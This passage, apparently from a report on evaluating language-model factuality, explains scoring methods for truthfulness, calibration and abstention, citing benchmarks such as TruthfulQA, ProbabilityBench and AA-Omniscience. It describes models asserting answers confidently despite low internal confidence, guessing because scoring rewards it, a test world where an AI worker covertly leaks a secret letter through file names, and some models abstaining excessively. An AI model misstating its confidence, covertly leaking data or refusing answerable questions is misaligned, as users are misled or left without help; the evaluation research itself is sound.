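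None of the scores in the table depends on how much the model tells the reader. "Marie Curie was a physicist" would score 100%. The usual remedy, which *HalluLens* (2025) describes along with SAFE, is a measure called F1@K. The evaluator chooses a number *K* of supported facts that a good answer should contain. With *S* supported claims, precision *P* is the share of claims that are supported, recall *R* is *S*/*K* (or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*), and

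F1@K = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

Whoever sets *K* has to judge how much readers want to know, and the score depends on that choice. For the ten claims about Curie, *P* is 0.7. If *K* is 10, *R* is also 0.7 and the answer scores 70%. If *K* is 64, *R* is about 0.11 and the score drops to 19%. *HalluLens* gives published results for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 when *K* is 64 and 66.4 when *K* is 178.

Google's test with supplied documents is much stricter. Cheng and colleagues fail the whole response if a single claim lacks support in the document, so the Curie answer would score zero however one split it. They also fail evasive responses, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" when the user asked for the reasons. This suits a lawyer who needs to rely on every line of a summary, but it gives the same score to a response with one small error and a response that is mostly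 invented.

The marks themselves are rather uncertain. Cheng and colleagues average the verdicts of two language models acting as judges. On 320 responses that people had also marked, one judge agreed with the people 76% of the time and the other 72%. The people had accepted about four in five responses, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with them more often. Such a judge would be useless, and Cheng and colleagues chose the two models with a measure that gives equal weight to recognising good and bad responses. Still, the small gap between Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) and GPT-5 (69.6%) on this test means very little.

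### TruthfulQA

Many of the questions in SimpleQA are about facts that few people know. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) instead has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and politics. One question is about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Many people wrongly believe that it causes arthritis, and a model trained to imitate their writing may repeat the belief.

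The benchmark counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world. It isn't enough for a claim to be widely believed or to be true within a tradition such as astrology. "I have no comment" counts as truthful because it states nothing false. Evans and colleagues proposed a similar definition of truthfulness in the same year.

The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The second result attracted attention because larger models usually do better on language tasks. Lin and colleagues considered two explanations. Larger models may learn popular falsehoods more thoroughly because they are better at imitating their training text, or the questions may have exploited weaknesses of large models unrelated to imitation.

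Lin and colleagues suggested that further training with a goal other than imitating web text would improve truthfulness more than making models larger. Later results are consistent with this. By January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was much larger than most of the models originally tested and had extensive post-training, was probably close to human performance on a revised version of the test. The early finding that larger models were less truthful is therefore best read as applying to models that mainly imitated text, not to all models.

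TruthfulQA became less useful as models improved, and Haas and colleagues list it among the benchmarks on which modern models score too well for the results to separate them. Its multiple-choice version, which evaluators could run without anyone judging written answers, was also flawed. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on it without seeing the questions, because the answers themselves gave clues. An audit of the benchmark, *judging by the cover*, found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones.

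The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer of similar length and format. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that models did not seem to exploit such clues much in early tests, but that newer models might. If they do, a high score on the old version could reflect use of the clues rather than truthfulness. The flaw does not affect the results for written answers, including the 58% figure.

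### Errors in the answer key

Errors in the answer key matter more as models get better. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, they make little difference to a model that scores 40%, but they can account for most of the apparent mistakes of one that scores 96%.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites an audit by Gema and colleagues that found errors in an average of 6.49% of questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. In virology the figure was 57%, though the sample was small. If all the errors in MMLU were wrong answers in the key, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 93.5%. A model could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because it had seen them in training.

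Experts make such mistakes too. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had contributed the problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, all of these answers were right, and the model scored 49 out of 50. Two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the answer key now allows more than one choice for them.

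When a model is as good as the people who wrote the answer key, a mismatch between its answer and the key is a reason to check both. Physicists can do this by repeating the calculation. For the founding date of a municipality, an evaluator can only look for a better source, which may not exist.

Evaluators also have little reason to recheck answers they marked right, so a mistake that a model shares with the key usually goes unnoticed. Shared mistakes are unlikely in TheoPhysEval, where the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. They are much more likely in a multiple-choice test, because there are only a few options and the model may have learned from the same faulty textbook as the person who wrote the key.

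### What accuracy leaves out

An accuracy score doesn't reflect how confident the model sounded. The grading instructions for SimpleQA Verified include a question asking for the names of Barack Obama's children. "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" counts as correct, as does a plain "Malia and Sasha". A response that suggests the name James and advises the user to check it counts as incorrect, as does a confident "James", even though the user would be much better off with the warning.

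Omissions are also hard to score. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is nearly all accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A score based on the claims in the text cannot reflect this omission. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts omissions by asking for three specific facts about a person or thing and marking any missing fact as wrong. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a measure of recall that accounts for the importance of each fact.

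Counting omissions can change which model looks better. In Google's image test, GPT-5 avoided contradicting the known facts in 64.7% of its responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 58.8%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts more often, in 67.7% of its responses compared with 59.9% for GPT-5.

Finally, these benchmarks mostly exclude questions without a single answer. SimpleQA's annotators had to reject such questions, and the people who checked Google's memory test treated an answer as inaccurate if they found sources on both sides. Haas and colleagues removed questions whose sources they could not reconcile. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because the facts in them are rarely debatable, and they warn that FActScore does not suit nuanced or disputed subjects. Official sources can also change their positions, which is one reason to avoid questions whose answers may change. These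 exclusions make the marking more reliable, but they also mean that Gemini 3 Pro's 76.4% on the memory test does not measure how well it would describe a disputed subject, such as the research on minimum wages.

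## Calibration: whether stated confidence matches the record

Calibration takes account of a model's confidence, which accuracy scores mostly leave out. A calibrated model is correct on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level.

### Measuring calibration

Evaluators rarely have many answers at exactly 70%, so they group answers with similar confidence into bins, often ten of equal width. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

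ECE = Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |*a* − *c*|.

The sum runs over the bins. *N* is the total number of answers, *n* is the number in a given bin, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *c* is their average confidence.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins:

Brier score = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (*c* − *y*)².

The sum runs over individual answers, *c* is the confidence in each answer, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better on both measures.

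Suppose a model answers twenty questions. It gives 90% confidence to ten answers, of which six are right, and 60% to the other ten, of which six are also right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 for the first ten and zero for the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15. For the Brier score, the answers at 90% contribute 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.3 and those at 60% contribute 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.4. Dividing the total by 20 gives 0.285.

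A second model gives the same twenty answers, each with 60% confidence. Twelve are right, so its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.24. It scores better than the first model on both measures, but its uniform confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check.

Researchers call the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones *discrimination*. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Both models score 0.5, since the first model's answers at 90% are right no more often than its answers at 60%. Two more invented models, which also get twelve of twenty right, show what discrimination adds:

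| Model | Right answers at each confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 at 90%, 6 of 10 at 60% | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| B | 12 of 20 at 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| C | 9 of 10 at 90%, 3 of 10 at 30% | 0 | 0.150 | 0.81 |
| D | 9 of 10 at 95%, 3 of 10 at 75% | 0.25 | 0.253 | 0.81 |

Model D's stated confidence is badly calibrated, but it would still be useful to someone who knew its record and could read 75% as "probably wrong". Its Brier score is nevertheless worse than model B's. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the Brier score is 0.24 plus a term for miscalibration minus a term for discrimination. These terms nearly cancel for D, which leaves its score close to 0.24. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC together.

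ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. If a model gets six of ten answers right at 90% confidence and nine of ten right at 60% confidence, its ECE is 0.30 with a separate bin for each group, but zero if one bin holds all twenty answers.

A pattern like model B's also appears in real data. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of deriving confidence from a model's internal probabilities, using true and false statements in eight languages. The paper's own method had an ECE of 0.06 in Hindi and 0.16 in English, which makes the Hindi confidence look better. But its AUROC was only 0.58 in Hindi, compared with 0.78 in English. Its Brier score in Hindi was 0.248, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by giving 50% to every statement.

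### Where the confidence comes from

Evaluators can calculate a model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. In a variant called P(True), they ask the model whether a proposed answer is true and use the probability it assigns to the word "True" as its confidence. Both methods require token probabilities, which many companies do not release. The probability of a particular wording can also differ from the probability that the answer is right, since a model that is sure of an answer may split its probability between "New York" and "New York City".

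Any chatbot can be asked to state its confidence as a number. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that this number is only generated text, and that training on text teaches a model how people talk about confidence, which may have little to do with how often they are right. This is a good reason to check the numbers, but they can still be informative. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 got 53% of 554 decisions right. Its token probabilities averaged 97%, while the confidence it stated when asked averaged 55%. The two measures were about equally good at separating right decisions from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.65.

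A third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would count as low confidence. Repeated sampling takes more computation, and it misses any error that the model makes every time. Training may not fix the second problem. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains they tracked only the consistency of the model's answers, so a model would still be confident in a myth that it always repeats.

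Finally, a model can express confidence through hedging words such as "probably" and "I think". Users normally see confidence in this form, but an evaluator has to convert the words into numbers, and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that people differ a lot in how much doubt they read into the same hedge.

### Why larger models look better calibrated

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that models can learn to predict whether they will answer a factual question correctly, and Lin, Hilton and Evans taught a model to express its uncertainty in words. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues credit this work with showing that models can express calibrated confidence under suitable prompts.

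Calibration was worse on harder questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 expert-level questions, and the first models tested on it typically had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. By August 2025, the calibration errors on its leaderboard ranged from 34% to 89%. The exam probably exaggerates everyday overconfidence, because contributors could submit only questions that had stumped several leading models. A model that bases its confidence on how well it usually does on similar questions will be too confident on questions chosen this way.

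Models with better scores do not necessarily have a better sense of when they are wrong. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer and a confidence on two multiple-choice tests. The median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. The results for school science questions include:

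| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 |

The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed. Gemma 3's low ECE therefore doesn't show that its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is close to chance. The same model would be expected to be badly overconfident on harder questions, and on TruthfulQA its accuracy fell to 67.1% and its ECE rose to 0.262.

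Developers can correct a model's confidence scores after training. One method, Platt scaling, fits a formula to a few hundred questions with known answers, then uses it to adjust the scores to better match the model's accuracy. It cut the ECE of the smallest Gemma model from 0.687 to 0.030 on the science questions. But the formula keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC stayed at 0.516. The correction turned an overconfident model into something like model B.

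Temperature scaling, a simpler method, cannot do even this for the weakest models. It converts confidence to log-odds, ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)), and divides them by a positive constant. Any confidence above 50% has positive log-odds, which stay positive after the division, so the new confidence is still above 50%. If the model is right 22.4% of the time, as the smallest Qwen model was on TruthfulQA, the ECE must exceed 0.276, and Shen measured 0.283.

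### Frontier models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were unknowable without local information, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Guessing at random among the four options and giving every guess 25% would produce an average Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both with 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question.

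The benchmark's main finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. This finding is weaker than it sounds because the two leaders have the same published score, and the Brier score also rewards discrimination (higher confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones). The five models that did worse than random guessing are better evidence that a strong general model can be poor at judging its own answers.

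Later models still vary widely in calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers. Its confidence in these averaged about 98%, but only about 82% were right. In the version of the test without buried evidence, Claude Fable 5 was right on 94.8% of its answers in the same confidence range, almost exactly its average confidence. But in both versions, only about 65% of its answers were right when its confidence was in the 80s.

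*Jev in Medicine* (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol made 180 of its 237 errors on medical questions with at least 90% confidence. A doctor who rechecked only the answers below 90% confidence would miss about three-quarters of the mistakes. This doesn't prove overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated model that gave 95% to every answer would make all its errors above 90%. Jev, a model built to return probabilities for a set of options, made only 14% of its errors with at least 90% confidence, but it made 346 errors in total.

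A model's calibration on one task is a poor guide to its calibration on another. GPT-6 Luna was underconfident on the exam questions in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026). It gave less than 90% confidence to 45 of its English answers, and only four of those were wrong. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 31 percentage points on one type of hallucination.

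A model may have no track record on a new kind of problem. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry and analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. After they removed conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's probabilities averaged 61.7%, but it settled only nine conjectures, or 10.3%. Its expected calibration error was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than giving every conjecture a 50% chance.

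The probabilities were still useful for choosing what to work on. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it had given at least 75%, but only five of the other 70, and its AUROC was 0.714. Model D showed the same pattern. However, nine successes, some with closely related proofs, are too few for a precise estimate. The overconfidence may also be smaller on problems that a mathematician picks, because a model that lists the problems it rates most highly will tend to list those it has overrated.

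### When the true probability is known

All these tests compare confidence with whether the answers were right, because nobody knows what the confidence in each answer should have been. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by inventing small worlds and computing the correct probabilities from their rules.

In one world, an AI worker leaks a secret letter half the time by placing it at a set position in a file name. The rest of the time, the letter there is random. Suppose an auditor knows only that the secret is one of eight letters, and the letter at that position is one of the eight. A leak would always produce this result, and chance would produce it 8 times in 26. The probability of a leak is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 8/26), or 76.5%. The model has to estimate this probability from a short memo about the case, which doesn't state the rule, and from other memos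 with their outcomes.

Dai and colleagues measure the error with KL divergence. For a true probability *p* and a reported probability *c*, it is

*p* ln(*p* ÷ *c*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *c*)),

which is zero only when the two are equal. Another world concerns papers submitted to reviewers, who accept 24.1% overall. Reporting 24.1% for every paper would be perfectly calibrated, just like model B. But one of the papers has an 86% chance of acceptance, and for that paper a report of 24.1% has a divergence above 0.8, while a report of 80% has one of about 0.01.

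Among 16 models, GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence on the reviewed papers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the leaks and on a third test world, about company defaults. More evidence did not always lower divergence; for example, GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 0.199 with no example papers to 0.411 with 50 example papers and their outcomes. These tests measure forecasting from a text, so a model could do well on them and still be overconfident when recalling facts such as birthdays.

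### Confidence that readers never see

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that calibration is different from admitting uncertainty. Calibration measures compare a model's probabilities with outcomes, but users read its sentences. Training on human ratings favours plain assertions even when the underlying probability is low. Suppose a model answers 50 trivia questions with 70% internal confidence in each answer and gets 35 right. Its expected calibration error is zero, but if every reply has the form "The answer is X", readers get no warning about the 15 wrong answers. A doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis but tells the patient it is definite misleads the patient in the same way, even if 60% of such diagnoses turn out to be correct.

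The example is sound, but it depends on where one measures confidence. An evaluator can score the model's sentences instead of its hidden probabilities. If a plain assertion counts as 100% confidence, the 50 trivia answers have an ECE of 0.30, and their Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.30. The model is badly calibrated on this measure, which is what DeVilling wants a measure to show. But it is hard to decide how much confidence a plain assertion conveys. If readers take "The answer is X" to mean about 90%, the ECE is 0.20.

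Many of the tests above score confidence that the model puts into words, but the model gives a number only because the evaluator asks for one, so an ordinary user may see none. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) measured this requested confidence separately from whether the model hedged or declined to answer. It gave 14 models 3,000 questions that they probably or certainly could not answer from what they had, and asked for their confidence in a separate turn. GPT-5.4-mini had the second-best calibration on the answers it gave without a hedge, but it hedged or declined on only 28% of the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku hedged or declined on 86% and was less well calibrated.

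These results support DeVilling's distinction, although GPT-5.4-mini, with an ECE of 0.37, was far from the perfectly calibrated model in the example. Claude 5 Sonnet had the best calibration and also hedged or declined on 74% of the questions, so a model can do fairly well at both.

Other researchers score the hedges directly by comparing how decisive each statement sounds, rated from 0 to 1, with how consistently the model gives the same answer in repeated samples. An overall score of 1 means that the wording matches the consistency throughout. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7. A model that never hedged would get about 0.5, because the score gives equal weight to every level of consistency.

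Measuring whether a model's hedging matches the consistency of its samples is closer to testing honesty than calibration. A model that repeats the same myth in every sample without hedging would get a perfect score, because its wording matches its consistency. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes how to train models to hedge in line with their samples, but an evaluator would still need to compare the hedges with the facts.

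Showing users a confidence score is only a partial solution. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence indicators changed how much participants initially trusted an answer (Augenstein, 2026, *When Should I Trust This?*). In the accompanying interviews and survey, people understood AI confidence in many different ways. Some may read 70% as the chance that the answer is right, and others as a rating of its quality.

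### A single claim

Calibration is measured over many claims, but someone who asks a chatbot one question cares about one answer. A model that gives 70% confidence to a false claim may still be perfectly calibrated, since three in ten claims at that confidence should be false.

The Brier score can mark a single claim: 0.09 if a claim given 70% is true, and 0.49 if it is false. The mark depends partly on luck, but it encourages the right behaviour. If a claim has probability *p* given what the model has to go on, and the model states *c*, its expected score is

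*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on what the model states, so the model does best by stating *p*. One mark shows little about whether the model stated *p*, except at the extremes. For example, a single false claim stated with 100% confidence shows that the confidence was too high.

The value of *p* depends on the information available. Dai and colleagues can calculate it for each case only because they decide what the memo reveals, and if the memo revealed everything, every probability would be 0 or 1. In ordinary use, evaluators must compare a claim with similar ones, and the result depends on which ones they choose. A model that gave 70% to every answer might be right on 95% of capital cities and 45% of birthdays. With equal numbers of each, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, but someone asking about a birthday would trust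 it too much. *Multicalibration* is a stricter standard that requires confidence to match accuracy within each group. It helps only with the groups the evaluator has thought of, and small groups provide too few answers for a reliable check.

An evaluator can show that a single answer is false by checking it against the facts, but needs a record of similar answers to show that 70% confidence was wrong. If the evidence itself is uncertain, as with the effect of a minimum wage on jobs, there may be no agreed outcomes to build that record from.

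## Abstention: how scoring rewards or punishes "I don't know"

Detecting that an answer is doubtful helps users only if the model changes its response. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, give each answer 0% confidence, and have no calibration error. Most users would be better off if it abstained. In their 2026 *Nature* paper, they argue that models keep guessing largely because of how evaluators score "I don't know".

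### Facts that appear once

The lower bound on hallucination, set by the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, is based on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. By Turing's estimate, another birthday statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about somebody new. A model that has to complete a statement about somebody new can only abstain or guess, and a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

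A pre-trained model usually guesses when it doesn't know an answer, because pre-training teaches it to imitate its training text, including how often the writers admit ignorance. People who mention a birthday in writing usually know the date, so a good imitation will usually supply a date too. Adding examples of "I don't know" would therefore not be enough to stop the guessing, and the proof holds even when the text contains many of them. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very poorly.

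The result does not explain every hallucination. Books and articles tend to be mentioned in several places, so few should appear only once, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suspect that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. The bound also does not explain why models still guess after post-training, which can teach them to abstain.

### Right-or-wrong marking

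Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know". A model's best guess has at least a small chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA. In a run for the *Nature* paper, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors.

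Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. In WildBench, a language model marks replies to real users out of ten. "I don't know" might still get only three or four points because it doesn't help the user, while a reply with some factual errors could get five or six. SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, gives the same mark to a faulty repair and to an admission that the model could not fix the bug. Some tests outside the main leaderboards do reward abstention. In one question from a test of social bias, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell.

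This shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing they cause, because the study did not include two otherwise identical models trained under different scoring rules. Developers also do not always follow the incentive. GPT-5-mini, for example, left 63.2% of the questions unanswered, which lowered its accuracy. Raters who prefer confident made-up answers to "I don't know" would also push models towards guessing, even if every benchmark changed its scoring.

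### When to answer

The traditional remedy, familiar from some multiple-choice exams, is to take away marks for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs *L* points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only when

*p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is zero and the model should always guess. If the penalty is 1, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

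On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, Model A answers all of them and gets 57 right. Model B answers 60, gets 54 right and abstains on the other 40.

| Penalty for an error | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 57 | 54 |
| 1 | 50% | 14 | 48 |
| 3 | 75% | −72 | 36 |
| 9 | 90% | −330 | 0 |

Model A scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer, *L*, is below about 0.08, where 57 − 43*L* = 54 − 6*L*. If the models know the same things, A's extra 40 guesses produced three right answers and 37 wrong ones, so anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer B.

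The same sum for the two OpenAI models also gives about 0.08. With any larger penalty, GPT-5-mini beats o4-mini.

How well the threshold works depends on how accurately the model estimates *p*. A model that is 80% sure of every answer is above the threshold for a penalty of 3, so it answers every question. If only 57% of its answers are right, it scores −72, the same as model A.

### Telling the model the rules

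Penalties for errors are an old idea, but evaluators have usually applied them only when scoring the answers. A model cannot adjust to a penalty it is not told about. Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which state in the question how right answers, errors and abstentions will be scored. A model that is unsure can then guess if errors carry no penalty and abstain if the penalty is high.

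They tested the idea with SimpleQA and four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The aim was to find out which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple consistency check against hallucination:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the first answer stands. If not, the model abstains.

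The evaluators first ran the test with ordinary questions, and then with questions that stated a rubric equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9. (The wording offered partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. If abstaining earns 75% of a mark, a model should answer when it is more than 75% sure, just as with a penalty of 3.)

Each pair of figures in the table gives the result per 100 questions, first without the check and then with it. The counts of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by one because of rounding.

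| Model | Right, ordinary question | Wrong, ordinary question | Score, stated penalty of 0 | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 61 | 28, 9 | 71, 73 | 46, 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 42 | 44, 14 | 50, 51 | 18, 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 36 | 47, 15 | 49, 51 | 22, 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 34 | 30, 20 | 46, 47 | 14, 17 |

On ordinary questions, the check removed many more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 lost about seven right answers and avoided about 30 errors. Accuracy still fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. With an open rubric, the check raised every model's score at every penalty.

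Part of this result comes from the penalty itself, not from telling the models about it. The consistency check also helps all four models when the ordinary questions carry a penalty of 1 that the models aren't told about, and Gemini 3 Pro goes from 43 to 52. The improvement at a penalty of 0 comes from a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers, because the consistency check has no effect when the rubric tells a model never to abstain.

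Without the check, telling the models about a penalty of 1 instead of applying it silently raised Grok 4's score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. The models abstained more as the penalty increased.

The models did not adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by replying "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means fewer than 90% of the model's answers were right, even though it was instructed to answer only if it was more than 90% sure.

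The check misses errors that a model makes both times. With the check in place, Claude Opus 4.5 still got about 20 in 100 questions wrong, which is more than a third of those it answered.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, so the scores themselves are out of date. More recent figures come from a benchmark with a single fixed penalty.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed easy or ambiguous ones. Jackson and colleagues accept that this might favour OpenAI's models, because the questions may resemble those models' phrasing.

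The models get no search tools. Before each question, the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. This goes halfway to an open rubric, since it tells a model that errors are worse than abstentions but not how much worse. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* incorrect, *p* partially correct and *a* abstentions. It amounts to a penalty of 1. A model scores 100 if it gets everything right, −100 if it gets everything wrong, and 0 if its right and wrong answers are equal in number.

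Artificial Analysis also reports a *hallucination rate*, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, or *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*). It shows how often the model answers wrongly when it could have abstained.

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, at 39% each, but GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81% brought its index down to about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model, got only 16% of the questions right but scored higher than GPT-5 because its hallucination rate was 26%.

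Soon afterwards, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with a score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its lead came mainly from greater knowledge, with accuracy 14 percentage points above Grok 4's. These figures imply that it got about 53% of the questions right and 40% wrong, so it rarely abstained.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a new version of the benchmark with 3,000 questions that leaves out those that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the original, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Models do about equally well on the published and private questions, which suggests that they have not simply memorised the published ones.

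This is a big improvement on a year earlier, when an index of 5 was enough to lead, but most of the improvement reflects higher accuracy. Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and index of 67 imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have hallucination rates of only 4%, so the model with the best overall score is not the one most likely to abstain when it can't answer correctly.

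### Too much abstention

A low hallucination rate does not show that a model is useful. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the next lowest rate after the two Gemini models, at 8%. In an earlier version of the ranking, Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, first, with 1%. Models this small cannot store much specialised knowledge, so they probably got these rates by abstaining on most of the test.

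The index handles this better, because a model that never answers gets 0 rather than a perfect score. But in the first results, a score of 0 would have placed fourth out of 36. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

Some tests cannot detect excessive abstention. Şenol and colleagues used only questions that the models probably or certainly could not answer, so a model that declined everything would have had a perfect record. To tell whether a model abstains too often, an evaluator also needs questions the model can answer.

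One way to find the correct answers a model misses by abstaining is to tell it to guess and count how many guesses are right. In the SimpleQA experiment, when GPT-5-mini was told to answer everything, its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was right, so its abstentions had been sensible on the whole. With guessing, its overall accuracy was slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, which suggests that the two models had about the same knowledge and differed mainly in how often they guessed.

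Claude Opus 4.5 had more to gain from guessing. It abstained on about a third of the ordinary questions, and when instructed to guess, it got nine more right per 100, a little over a quarter of those it had declined. With a penalty of 1, it was still right to decline them as a group, but it may have been very likely to get some of them right.

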